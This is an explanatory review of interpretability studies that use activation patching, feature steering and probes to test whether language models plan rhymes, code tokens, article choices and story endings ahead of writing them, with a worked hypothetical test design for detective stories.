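Ma and Rui also replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer at once. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of lines that then rhymed with the other prompt's word.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
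|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The high figures for the last word are unsurprising, because replacing the hidden state at "fright" in every layer has practically the same effect as writing "fear" in the prompt. These figures mainly measure how well each model rhymes with a word in its prompt, but they are useful for comparison with the newline patch. The newline patch had about four-fifths as much effect as the last-word patch in Gemma-3-27B and almost none in Qwen3-32B.

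In two controls, replacing the hidden state at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have redirected the rhymes. Steering with average differences, much as Maar and colleagues did, also reproduced the handoff. Steering at the newline succeeded in 85 to 95 per cent of cases in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama. These runs used ten rhyme families and many more prompts, so the evidence for the handoff is not limited to five pairs.

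Information often moves between positions as it passes through the layers. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), models had to repeat the subject of an earlier sentence, and the position where patching worked moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones. The model has to give its answer at the final token, so the information has to end up there. In a couplet, the newline comes several tokens before the model has to produce the rhyme, which makes the handoff more suggestive of preparation.

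But the handoff could involve only the sound. A patch from the "fear" prompt might carry "rhyme with *ear*" to the newline without carrying a specific word, such as "appear", which ended one of the patched lines. The model would then not yet have chosen a word. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed, so their test cannot show whether the patch carried a specific word or only the sound. They also measured only the end of the line. Maar and colleagues provide evidence that the newline in this model shapes the words before the rhyme. Their regeneration scores were similar for steering at the newline and at the last word.

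### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui looked for the heads that perform the handoff. Patching heads one at a time at the newline, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word, and patched the top few together. The top three heads directed at least 95 per cent of their attention to the last word, but patching only those three had almost no effect. Patching five heads switched 46 per cent of lines to the other rhyme.

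A stricter method, *path patching*, isolates the effect of information passing through particular heads. The researchers first ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then ran the unmodified "fright" prompt and inserted the recorded outputs of the chosen heads. Any effect must therefore have passed from the last word through those heads to the newline. Patching the five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, redirected 57 per cent of lines. Replacing the newline's whole hidden state at the best layer redirected 63 per cent, so the five heads reproduced 90 per cent of that effect. Patching random sets of heads, or heads chosen for their attention to the comma, had no effect.

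The figure of 90 per cent is uncertain. Success rates for the whole-state patch ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the five prompt pairs, and the researchers chose five heads because that number gave the best result on the same pairs. With five to nine heads, the rate varied between 44 and 57 per cent, and with 15 it fell to 32. Testing the same five heads on new couplets would show whether they carry other rhymes. Still, it is reasonably clear that a small group of heads does most of the copying, because patching the feed-forward network, the other main component of each layer, had no effect.

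### Three claims about small models

Jacopin stayed closer to the original method and used transcoder features. He divided the Claude result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation. If a model chooses the rhyme at the last moment, an intervention will also work at only one position, just before the rhyme. The other two claims make the Claude result evidence of planning.

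The four models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin paired them with publicly available transcoders, giving seven combinations for his main test. Unlike the researchers in the Claude study, he had no tool for tracing a completed rhyme back to the features that produced it, so he searched for features that push the model towards writing a particular word. Such features are likely to act on the next token, and may not be the ones a model would use to represent a word it will write later.

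In the first experiment, each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words rhyming with "about" and injected a feature for "around", trying this at every position and at eight strengths. Intervening at the final token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" in Gemma 2 from about 5 in 100 million to 48 per cent, but intervening at the newlines did not change it.

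He then analysed 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature from earlier runs. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, always peaking at the final prompt token. Only two of the seven main combinations of model and transcoder reached probabilities high enough to change the text noticeably.

Random features also had their largest effect at the final token, although that effect was much smaller. The next word is easiest to influence at the final token. Jacopin therefore accepts only a weak form of the first claim, which provides little evidence about planning.

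In April, Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the planning site found in Claude also existed in small versions of Gemma and Llama. That site was the final prompt token. In a note added in July, he corrected the paper, restricting the claim to the effect appearing at a single position and stating that the newline has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

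### Letting the model write the whole line

When a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the experiment with prompts that ended at the newline after the third line, so the model had to write the entire fourth line. He intervened at that newline and collected 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder.

In Gemma 2, the intervention strongly affected the start of the line but hardly changed the rhyme at the end. The injected word "around" opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the intervention. One typical line, "Around the town, she went about", still rhymes with the third line. In Claude, a word injected at the newline appeared at the end of the line instead.

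Lines ending in a word that rhymes with "around" did become slightly more common, at 38 of 720 with the intervention compared with 21 without it. But some of these lines ended in "around" itself. Without them, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be chance. When Jacopin excluded every line containing "around" anywhere, the counts were 0 with the intervention and 17 without it. He concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced on its own. That does not follow, because this exclusion left only 17 of the 720 steered lines, and at the normal rate fewer than one of them would have ended in the right sound.

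### Replacing the newline's entire state

The transcoder may have lacked the right features, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which does not rely on features. He paired poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each poem. He copied the hidden states at the newline in every layer from one poem to the other, then let Gemma 2 write the fourth line.

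The line rhymed with the other poem in 11 of 1,260 samples with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma rhymed with its own third line in 384 samples with the patch and 357 without. If the patch had transferred the rhyme completely, several hundred lines should have rhymed with the other poem. Jacopin calculates that the experiment could have detected an effect on as few as 1.4 per cent of lines.

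The newline's hidden states differed measurably between the two poems, so it did contain information about the third line. The patch also had a small effect on how the line began. With the patch, 33 lines opened with the last word of the other poem's third line, compared with 4 without it. As in the largest Qwen and Llama models, the information was present but did not determine the rhyme.

This test covers only one model, because the small Llama rarely rhymed on poems of this form. Jacopin also does not report the result of patching the last word of the third line, which would have been a useful check. If that changed the rhyme in most of the lines where Gemma rhymes, it would show that the method could have detected an effect at the newline.

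### How to read a null result

Researchers can interpret a patch that leaves the rhyme unchanged only if they know the same method works somewhere in the same model. Ma and Rui found that in Qwen3-0.6B, even patching the last word gave the other rhyme only 1 per cent of the time, so researchers cannot conclude anything about planning from the failure at the newline. In Qwen3-32B, patching the last word worked 76 per cent of the time, so the failure at the newline needs another explanation.

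The simplest explanation is that the model gets the rhyme directly from the rhyme word. At each token of the second line, it can attend to "fright" in the first, whatever the newline contains. All three studies leave this open, and Ma and Rui provide good evidence for it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word still worked in layers where the newline could already have copied the original sound. The second line must therefore have been getting the rhyme from the word itself.

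A model that rereads the first line to find a rhyme could still be planning, even if it stores nothing at the newline. After writing "and hoped that", it could look back at "fright", select "night" as an ending, and choose the next few words to lead there. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test suggests that something like this happens, because even the models that don't respond to steering at the newline write lines that favour the coming rhyme. They may plan only a short way ahead, given what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3.

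A model may also have two copies of the information and need only one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that backup components can take over when researchers disable the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. The backup is usually incomplete. In one study the guide cites, it made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the main component's effect was still visible. Gemma-3-27B has this kind of backup, since it can still rhyme when researchers block either the last word or the newline. To look for a hidden role of the newline in Qwen or Llama, researchers could block attention from the second line to the last word and then patch the newline, but none of the three studies did this.

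Alternatively, the plan may be spread over several positions, so that changing one is not enough. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports an example from a task about word meanings, where patching three positions together worked better than patching any one or two. Ma and Rui found a similar pattern among attention heads at a single position. One, two or three heads had almost no effect, but five had a large one. If they had tested only single heads, they might have concluded that attention was not involved.

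None of the studies rules out a plan spread over several positions, but their paired prompts limit where it could be. Jacopin's two poems are identical before the last word of the third line, so the model's hidden states are too. When the model begins the fourth line, any difference between the two plans must therefore be at that last word, the newline, or any punctuation between them. Patching all of these positions in every layer wouldn't show where the plan is, because it would just recreate the other poem. A better test would change the last word but keep the newline's original hidden states. If the rhyme still changed completely, the model would not need the newline. If the rhyme changed only when both positions were changed, the plan would depend on both.

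An experiment can also miss a plan because it uses the wrong features. This is a serious weakness of Jacopin's steering experiments, because he selected features for their effect on the next word, and that is where they had their effect. Whole-state patching avoids the problem because it replaces everything at the newline, including anything researchers haven't identified. Jacopin can therefore rule out this explanation for Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, but not for his other three models. Ma and Rui can rule it out for every model they patched. Maar and colleagues used average differences, which could miss a plan that varies from line to line, although the same directions did work at the newline in two Gemma models.

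Finally, the model may be too small, which Jacopin cannot rule out and considers consistent with his results. The two larger studies show that size alone is not the explanation. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and does not use the newline for rhymes, whereas the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 does. Within Gemma 3, the behaviour appears somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Differences in how the models divide text into tokens don't explain the results either. Gemma treats the comma and the newline as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. But Gemma-3-12B divides text the same way as Gemma-3-27B and shows no effect at the newline. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the architecture or the training.

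## Telling planning from improvisation

A model that takes its rhyme directly from "fright" could settle on "night" at the start of the second line, halfway through it, or only when the last word is due. The couplet rhymes in every case, so changing the rhyme doesn't reveal when the model chose the word. Two studies therefore apply a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it affects both the later word and the words that prepare for it.

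### A procedure for finding plans

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this standard into a partly automatic procedure. They applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each layer's feed-forward network into 16,384 features.

The procedure is to take a text the model has already written and check whether the model, when it was about to write one token, was already working towards a later one. In Claude's carrot couplet, the current token might be "like" and the later one "rabbit". A feature must pass two tests to count as planning.

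The first test is *future-token encoding*. An active feature adds a direction w to the hidden state. The researchers multiply w by the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. The feature passes if the later token, such as "rabbit", gets one of the ten highest scores. A feature that passes pushes the model towards writing that token if nothing else intervenes.

The second test is *precursor influence*. The researchers subtract the direction at an earlier position,

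h → h − α · w,

and let the model continue from there. The current token has to change, at least one token between it and the later token has to change, and the later token has to disappear from the output.

If a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only immediately before it, the researchers call this improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the later token is already in the prompt, since the feature may just be responding to the prompt. They also use this label if steering produces gibberish, since the steering may have damaged the model rather than removed a plan.

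Testing every feature separately would take too long. With 26 layers and a text of 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The procedure narrows them down as follows:

1. Find a small set of features that preserves at least 60 per cent of the current token's probability when the researchers set all the others to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
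2. Keep the features that promote some later token, and group those that promote the same token at the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members.
3. Subtract the directions of a whole group at once, at several strengths, and check for the three changes.
4. If a group passes, work backwards to the earliest position where suppressing its features still removes the later token.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token, to find those that the model uses for improvisation.

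### One couplet and sixty programs

Given the first line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues ran the procedure at every token before the rhyme and found no features that passed both tests. They then examined the features behind "habit" by hand. One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the final token. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, combining sound and subject at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise too.

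The result covers a single couplet, and the first test can only detect a plan for a particular word. Gemma's features for the sound "et" could have shaped the whole line and still failed the test, because they don't promote any one word. The features also don't capture anything that attention copies from one position to another. Jacopin's patching experiment on a Gemma 2 of the same size didn't depend on features, and it also found no plan, at least at the newline.

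The procedure did find plans in computer code. The researchers used 60 short Python exercises from the collection Mostly Basic Programming Problems, all of which the instruction-tuned model solves. In one, the model had to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects the second item in each pair. When the model was about to write the comma after "marks", features at "sorted" already promoted "1". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, which sorts the pairs by subject. The comma makes sense only if an instruction follows, so writing it is a step toward the "1" eight tokens later.

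In another exercise, the model has to write a program that finds the largest number a list of digits can form. Its program normally sorts the digits first. When researchers suppressed the features for "sort", the model wrote a program that returns the largest single digit. This is fairly convincing evidence of planning because the new program is wrong but coherent, so suppressing the features did not simply break the model.

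The procedure classified 13 of the 60 exercises as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among these 24 exercises, all six would have been in the planning group about 1.3 per cent of the time. But the planning exercises may have been harder, and the researchers report no comparison between exercises of equal difficulty.

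The base model sometimes planned and still failed. When it had to calculate tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), it had features for "2", which the correct formula needs, but also for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When the minus-sign features were suppressed, the model produced the correct formula. In the digit exercise, it worked towards "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan rather than creating the ability to plan.

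### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation must cause the later word, and it must also cause a context that suits, or *licenses*, that word. The simplest such context is a single word that has to agree with the next one.

| Choice | What the model has to complete | Later word | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | A sentence naming the person who handles financial records | accountant | an |
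| "is" or "are" | A count of the dogs that remain when four out of five have gone | 1 | is |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish for "the") | A Spanish sentence naming the sea animal with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | el |

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 458 examples of the first task, 360 of the second and 411 of the third. Every model usually wrote "a" when that was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", even when the noun needed "an". Larger models correctly wrote "an" more often, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

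In the task about animals, the researchers supplied the verb themselves, sometimes the wrong one. The small models still gave the right number, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb that came before it. This is a simple example of the difference between forward and backward planning, and a test of the number alone would not detect it.

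The researchers found features for "accountant" at "is", just before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. The two mid-sized models had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded, which probably explains some of their errors. The interventions hardly affected cases that needed "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and requires no plan.

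The same result could occur if the direction for "accountant" happens to raise the score for "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, such as those for "say *an*". They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression, but that seems less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models plan in the same way.

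Planning did not transfer well to every agreement task. In Spanish, no model recognised more than 60 per cent of the cases that need "la", and the researchers found few planning features. They also tested ten Chinese sentences that require a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in larger models.

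Instruction tuning had no consistent effect here. Base models did slightly better on "an", and instruction-tuned models did much better on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the difference comes from the data, since the "an" task resembles ordinary text and the "is" task involves arithmetic. This inconsistency makes it harder to generalise from the 13 programming exercises on which the base Gemma did badly.

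### Late rhymes in Qwen3

These tasks require the model to prepare one word, but a couplet may require it to prepare a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and Qwen3-14B completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. They then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model back through the features that produced them.

The larger models usually begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features represent its sound. The model then uses that sound to choose the last word of the second line.

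Interventions support this account. Strengthening the features that mark the approaching end of a line made all but the smallest model produce a rhyme more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". With the same features reversed, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20 per cent of the couplets they had previously rhymed.

The researchers next tried to replace the model's representation of the sound at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their usual activity. Qwen3-14B then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, or up to 60 per cent if only the vowel had to match. The representation therefore affects the later rhyme, which is forward planning.

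To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model fill in each missing word with the steering still on. If the steered wording prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original wording. But it produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

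The researchers also switched the steering off and measured how often the model returned to the original rhyme. It did so nearly 60 per cent of the time after the steered wording and nearly 100 per cent after the original wording. The near-100 figure is high by design, because the researchers used only couplets that had rhymed, and a model that always picks the most likely next word will choose the same ending when given the same words. The 60 per cent figure is more informative, as the steered wording evidently left plenty of room for the original rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 shows no strong backward planning in couplets, although the results for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters lean slightly in that direction.

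### Comparing steering with ordinary sampling

Steering changed the words before the rhyme. The researchers measured this effect by counting the tokens that the original and steered lines share before they first differ. The fewer tokens they share at the start, the earlier steering changed the line.

Without steering, greedy decoding would give the same line every time, so any difference comes from the push. But two words may be almost equally likely at some point in the line, and a slight disturbance could tip the model from one to the other. Hanna and Ameisen therefore compared steering with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. Sampling changes the wording without changing the sound that the line has to match, and it shows how easily the line varies anyway. If the most probable token has a 70 per cent chance at every step of an eight-token line, a sampled line will share on average

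0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁸ ≈ 2.2

tokens with the greedy one before they diverge. Steering has to leave a shorter shared opening than that to suggest anything more than normal variation.

One of their couplets begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and Qwen3-14B continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Suppose the researchers steer the model towards words that rhyme with "night". The last two lines in the table are made up, and each word counts as one token.

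| Version | Second line | Words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hope flickers where the shadows laid | 6 |
| Sampled, no steering | Hope flickers where the embers fade | 4 |
| Steered, greedy | Hope flickers through the endless night | 2 |

The steered line diverges after two words and the sampled line after four, so steering changed the line more than sampling did. To test whether the change helps set up the new rhyme, the researchers would remove "night" and "laid" and have the steered model complete "Hope flickers through the endless" and "Hope flickers where the shadows". If, over many couplets, 70 per cent of the steered openings led to the new rhyme and only 30 per cent of the original ones did, the new wording would be helping to set it up. If both led to it 40 per cent of the time, the wording would be different but no better suited to the rhyme.

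In the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering changed the line no more than sampling did. In the models with 8 and 14 billion, it changed the line more than sampling did, even when the researchers decoded the steered line greedily. The rhyme features therefore influence earlier words in the larger models. Together with the completion test, this result suggests that the influence does little to prepare for the rhyme.

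Sampling is not an ideal comparison, because it doesn't disturb the hidden states. Steering equally strongly with unrelated features would show whether the rhyme features have a special effect on the wording. The standard may also become easier to meet as models grow. If a larger model is more confident about each token, its sampled lines will match the original for longer, so steering can change the wording sooner than sampling does without having any greater effect than before. The count also stops at the first difference, so replacing "the" with "a" affects it as much as rewriting the rest of the line.

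### The conflict over Qwen3

Three quite different studies got different results on Qwen3 models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that patching the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme in any Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen could change both the rhyme and the earlier words in two of those models. Maar and colleagues reported backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3.

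| | Patching (Ma and Rui) | Feature steering (Hanna and Ameisen) | Average-difference steering (Maar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last word and newline, separately | End of the first line | Last word and newline, separately |
| Change | Whole hidden state replaced | Old rhyme features × −3, new ones × 7 | 1.5 × the difference between two rhyme families |
| Second line | First three words supplied | Model writes all of it | Model writes all of it |
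| Outcome | Final rhyme | Final rhyme, shared opening, fit of the wording | Final rhyme, regenerated last word, next-token probabilities |

The position explains most of the conflict with the patching study. Hanna and Ameisen say they pushed at the end of the first line, and in related tests they identify features on its last word. They did not test a newline separately. Ma and Rui also found an effect at the last word, and it grew with model size. Patching that word in every layer redirected 1 per cent of lines in the smallest Qwen3, 15 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters, 53 per cent at 8 billion and 63 per cent at 14 billion. The two studies therefore agree that the larger models get the rhyme from the end of the first line.

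The newline in Qwen3 could in principle still influence how the second line starts, although nothing in the three studies suggests that it does. Ma and Rui supplied the line's first three words, so patching the newline could not change them. They would also have recorded no effect if the patch had changed the rest of the line's wording but not its rhyme.

The interventions also differ in strength. Patching inserts a hidden state that the model produced in another run, whereas multiplying features by seven probably pushes the hidden state outside its normal range. But Hanna and Ameisen picked out rhyme features with an automatic rule that they estimate misses many of them, so their intervention may have left part of the original sound in place. That would make both the rhyme and the wording harder to change.

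Researchers still disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues remove the first line in their regeneration test and count any excess over chance as evidence. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and the steering, and test whether the steered wording does better than the original. Their test could miss a small effect of the wording that the regeneration test would pick up, because the model has a much stronger cue to the rhyme.

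Both results could therefore be right. In a minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyme word before the model wrote it, often when the word needed a short lead-up, such as "in the" before "night". If the model prepares only the last few words, a regeneration test will show that "in the" favours "night" but will find no preparation in most of the line.

An experiment to distinguish an early choice from a late lookup has to control when the model has access to the original rhyme sound. Using the couplet about fury, researchers could replace Qwen3-14B's hidden states at "stayed" and the newline with those from a first line ending in "bright". They would let the model write the first half of the second line, then restore the original states and let it finish.

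If the line ends in "laid" or "fade", the model looked up the sound late. If it still ends in "night", the model must have carried the new rhyme forward in the second line, either in the words or in their hidden states. Deleting the first line and regenerating the last word from text alone would help show which of the two carried it. Repeating the swap with only the last word, then only the newline, would show which position matters. None of the three studies changed the states for only part of the line.

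### When the standard is too strict

A writer can decide on an ending that needs no preparation. Hanna and Ameisen discuss this in their repeat of Dong and colleagues' animal experiment. Their probes predicted the story's animal from the end of the prompt, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and near 0.6 for two Qwen3 models. They then took one prompt and replaced the hidden states at its last token, in every layer, with those from a second prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the story switched to the second prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time and usually kept its original one.

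They also point out that the lead-up is generic. In one story, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. They consider planning unlikely in such cases because the model doesn't need to prepare the context.

The failed patch is better evidence for this than the generic wording, because a model could choose the fox at the end of the prompt and still call it small and curious. The patch is not conclusive either, since it changed only one position and the model could still use the opening of the story. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features determine the animal, an intervention would have to change them all.

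They defend the second condition by arguing that planning means working out the steps towards a goal, so representing the goal isn't enough. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that whether a representation counts as a plan depends on the task. The same early representation of a fox would count if the story needed to mention a bushy tail in the previous clause, but not if the fox needed no setup. They avoid this problem by reporting the two conditions separately, which also lets them say that forward planning develops before backward planning in Qwen3.

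Nainani and colleagues assume, rather than show, that planning always affects the words in between, and they say their definitions are incomplete. Their rule about words in the prompt is also a serious limitation for fiction. If a detective story has named the doctor by page three and the researchers test the model from there, they have to answer "can't say" about whether it planned to make him guilty, even if it clearly did.

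### When the standard is too lax

The tests for precursor influence require the words to change, but the change need not relate to the later word. Any push that diverts the model early enough can therefore satisfy them, and Nainani and colleagues report no comparison with random pushes in these tests. They exclude nonsensical output, but admit they can't tell whether it means they switched off a plan or pushed the model outside its normal range. They propose automatic limits on repetition and improbable text.

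One of their own examples, the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, shows the danger. They trace the plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At "find", the model has not yet read "tetrahedral", so its hidden state would be the same for any exercise that started with those words and can't contain a plan for this formula. The feature may generally promote digits, or suppressing it may disturb the model's code in some other way. The appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1", which adds to the doubt because "1" was already in the text and should have led to a "can't say".

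The completion test used by Hanna and Ameisen is harder to pass by accident, because the new wording has to make the new rhyme more likely. They applied a similar standard to prose by steering models towards words such as "night" and "dream" in the middle of children's stories. Instead of following a cat, a girl in one story "saw a cat in the night". Other stories included a "recurring dream". These phrases prepare for the injected word, but even in Qwen3-14B, no more than about 10 per cent of outputs contained the word, remained coherent and had a suitable lead-up. Because the researchers chose the words, the successes show that the model can prepare for a word when steered towards it, but not how often it chooses one itself.

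## A worked test for a planned story ending

The two-part standard also suits a detective story, where the later content is the culprit and the words that prepare for it are the clues. No published study seems to have applied the full standard to a culprit, a twist or any other ending that the model was free to choose. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) came closest in *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models*. They had language models write 25-paragraph whodunits, stopped each story at several paragraph breaks, sampled 5 to 20 continuations from each break, and counted how often each suspect turned out guilty. They were studying whether the stories play fair with the reader, so they did not need to examine hidden states.

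The illustrative test below adds hidden states to their method. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are made up except those from named studies.

### Leaving the culprit open

The test needs an open model with its thinking mode switched off. The researcher prompts it to write a mystery in twelve paragraphs. A will has disappeared from a country house, and only the doctor or the niece could have taken it. The story must name the thief only in the last paragraph, and the earlier details must fit the solution.

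The prompt must not name the culprit. The prompt in Wagner and colleagues' appendix gives the model the true culprit's name before every paragraph. If the researchers also used that prompt for the continuations, the ending was already decided, and a probe could have succeeded just by picking up the name from the prompt. The culprit did vary across continuations, which suggests that the researchers left the name out at that stage, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

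Even with a neutral prompt, a model can choose one culprit far more often than others. Wagner and colleagues found a culprit called Blackwood in nine of ten stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers in this example therefore write 60 versions of the prompt, varying the house, the missing object, the suspects' names and the order in which the prompt mentions them. They have the model write 100 complete stories from each version and keep only the versions in which each suspect is guilty in 40 to 60 stories.

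### Finding where the odds leave 50/50

Next, the researchers take single stories and sample 100 continuations from each of the eleven paragraph breaks. One story might give these results:

| Continuations start after paragraph | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor guilty, out of 100 | 52 | 47 | 54 | 73 | 81 | 94 |

The odds seem to move away from 50/50 in paragraph 6. A smaller shift would be less convincing, because even if the true odds stayed at 50/50 throughout, each break would have about a 6 per cent chance of producing a split of 60 to 40 or wider, and nearly half of all stories would show at least one such split. The researchers therefore draw another 100 continuations from the break they picked and estimate the odds from those alone.

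Researchers also have to check the early breaks, because one suspect can become the most likely culprit within a few paragraphs. Wagner and colleagues collected stories with four suspects each from Gemini 3 Flash. After the first paragraph, the eventual culprit was not guilty in more than half of the continuations for any of ten stories. After the third paragraph, with 22 still to come, the eventual culprit was guilty in more than half of the continuations for seven of the ten.

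If one ending becomes the most likely early in the story, that doesn't show that the model planned it. Suppose the doctor washes his hands twice in paragraph 6. The odds would change at the same paragraph break whether the model favored him before writing that detail or began to favor him because of it.

### Comparing the probe with the text

The researchers now train a probe to predict which suspect will turn out guilty from the hidden state at the break after paragraph 6. They train a text-only predictor to do the same from the prompt and the first six paragraphs. All prefixes and continuations of a story must stay in the same data split, as in the study by Jung and colleagues. Keeping all stories from the same version of the prompt together is safer still, since they share a house, a missing object and probably some clues.

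The text-only predictor needs to be trained on the same stories as the probe, so that it can also learn how this model writes mysteries. Wagner and colleagues asked a language model to guess the culprit while taking events at face value. On stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, its guess was wrong at 80 per cent of paragraphs, whereas the most frequent culprit in the sampled continuations was right at 69 per cent. The guesses were worse than chance because the stories were meant to mislead. A probe trained on hundreds of such stories would easily do better, but only because it had learned that the obvious suspect is usually innocent.

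Suppose resampling puts the accuracy ceiling at 74 per cent, the text-only predictor scores 62 per cent, and the probe scores 69 per cent. The 7-point difference is easier to distinguish from chance with more test stories. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20 per cent of stories, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 16 points with 100 stories and from about 3 to 11 with 500. A control task would show how much the probe can learn by memorising.

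### Patching between two stories

For the patching step, the researchers pair two stories from the same version of the prompt, both stopped after paragraph 6. The doctor is guilty in about 70 per cent of continuations of one story, the *recipient*, and the niece is guilty in about 70 per cent of continuations of the other, the *donor*. They copy the donor's hidden state at the paragraph break into the recipient, without changing its text, and let the model write paragraphs 7 to 12. They reverse the roles in half the pairs, in case patches tend to favour one suspect.

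Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, ran a similar test on factual answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompts repeatedly, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Copying a hidden state from a correct run into an incorrect one produced a correct answer in 33 per cent of trials. Copying it from another incorrect run did so in 12.5 per cent, about as often as a fresh run without a patch (10.4 per cent). The equivalent control for the mystery is a patch from a different story that also leans towards the doctor. It disturbs the recipient just as much but shouldn't favour the niece.

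Each direction of patching needs its own baseline. Akarlar also patched hidden states from false runs into correct ones, and 87.5 per cent of the answers became false. The paper compares this with the same 10.4 per cent, but that is how often fresh runs were correct. Nearly 90 per cent of fresh, unpatched runs were not correct, so the patch's effect may be much smaller than it looks. In the mystery, the baseline is a new batch of unpatched continuations from the recipient's own break.

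The researchers don't know in advance which layer matters, or whether the information is at the break or at the full stop before it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, notes that researchers normally sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs. The best setting in a sweep does well partly by chance, so the researchers use ten pairs to choose a layer and position, then test that setting on new pairs.

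### How many stories

A patch at one position is unlikely to reverse the odds completely, because six paragraphs about the doctor are still in the text. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise of 15 percentage points in how often the niece is guilty. They compare the niece patch with the same-culprit patch, which might itself weaken the doctor's lead because it comes from a different story. In a bad case, the same-culprit patch leaves the odds at 50/50, and the researchers need to detect a rise in the niece's share from 50 to 65 per cent.

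They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size (80 per cent power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of independent stories for each kind of patch is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.50 · 0.50 + 0.65 · 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166,

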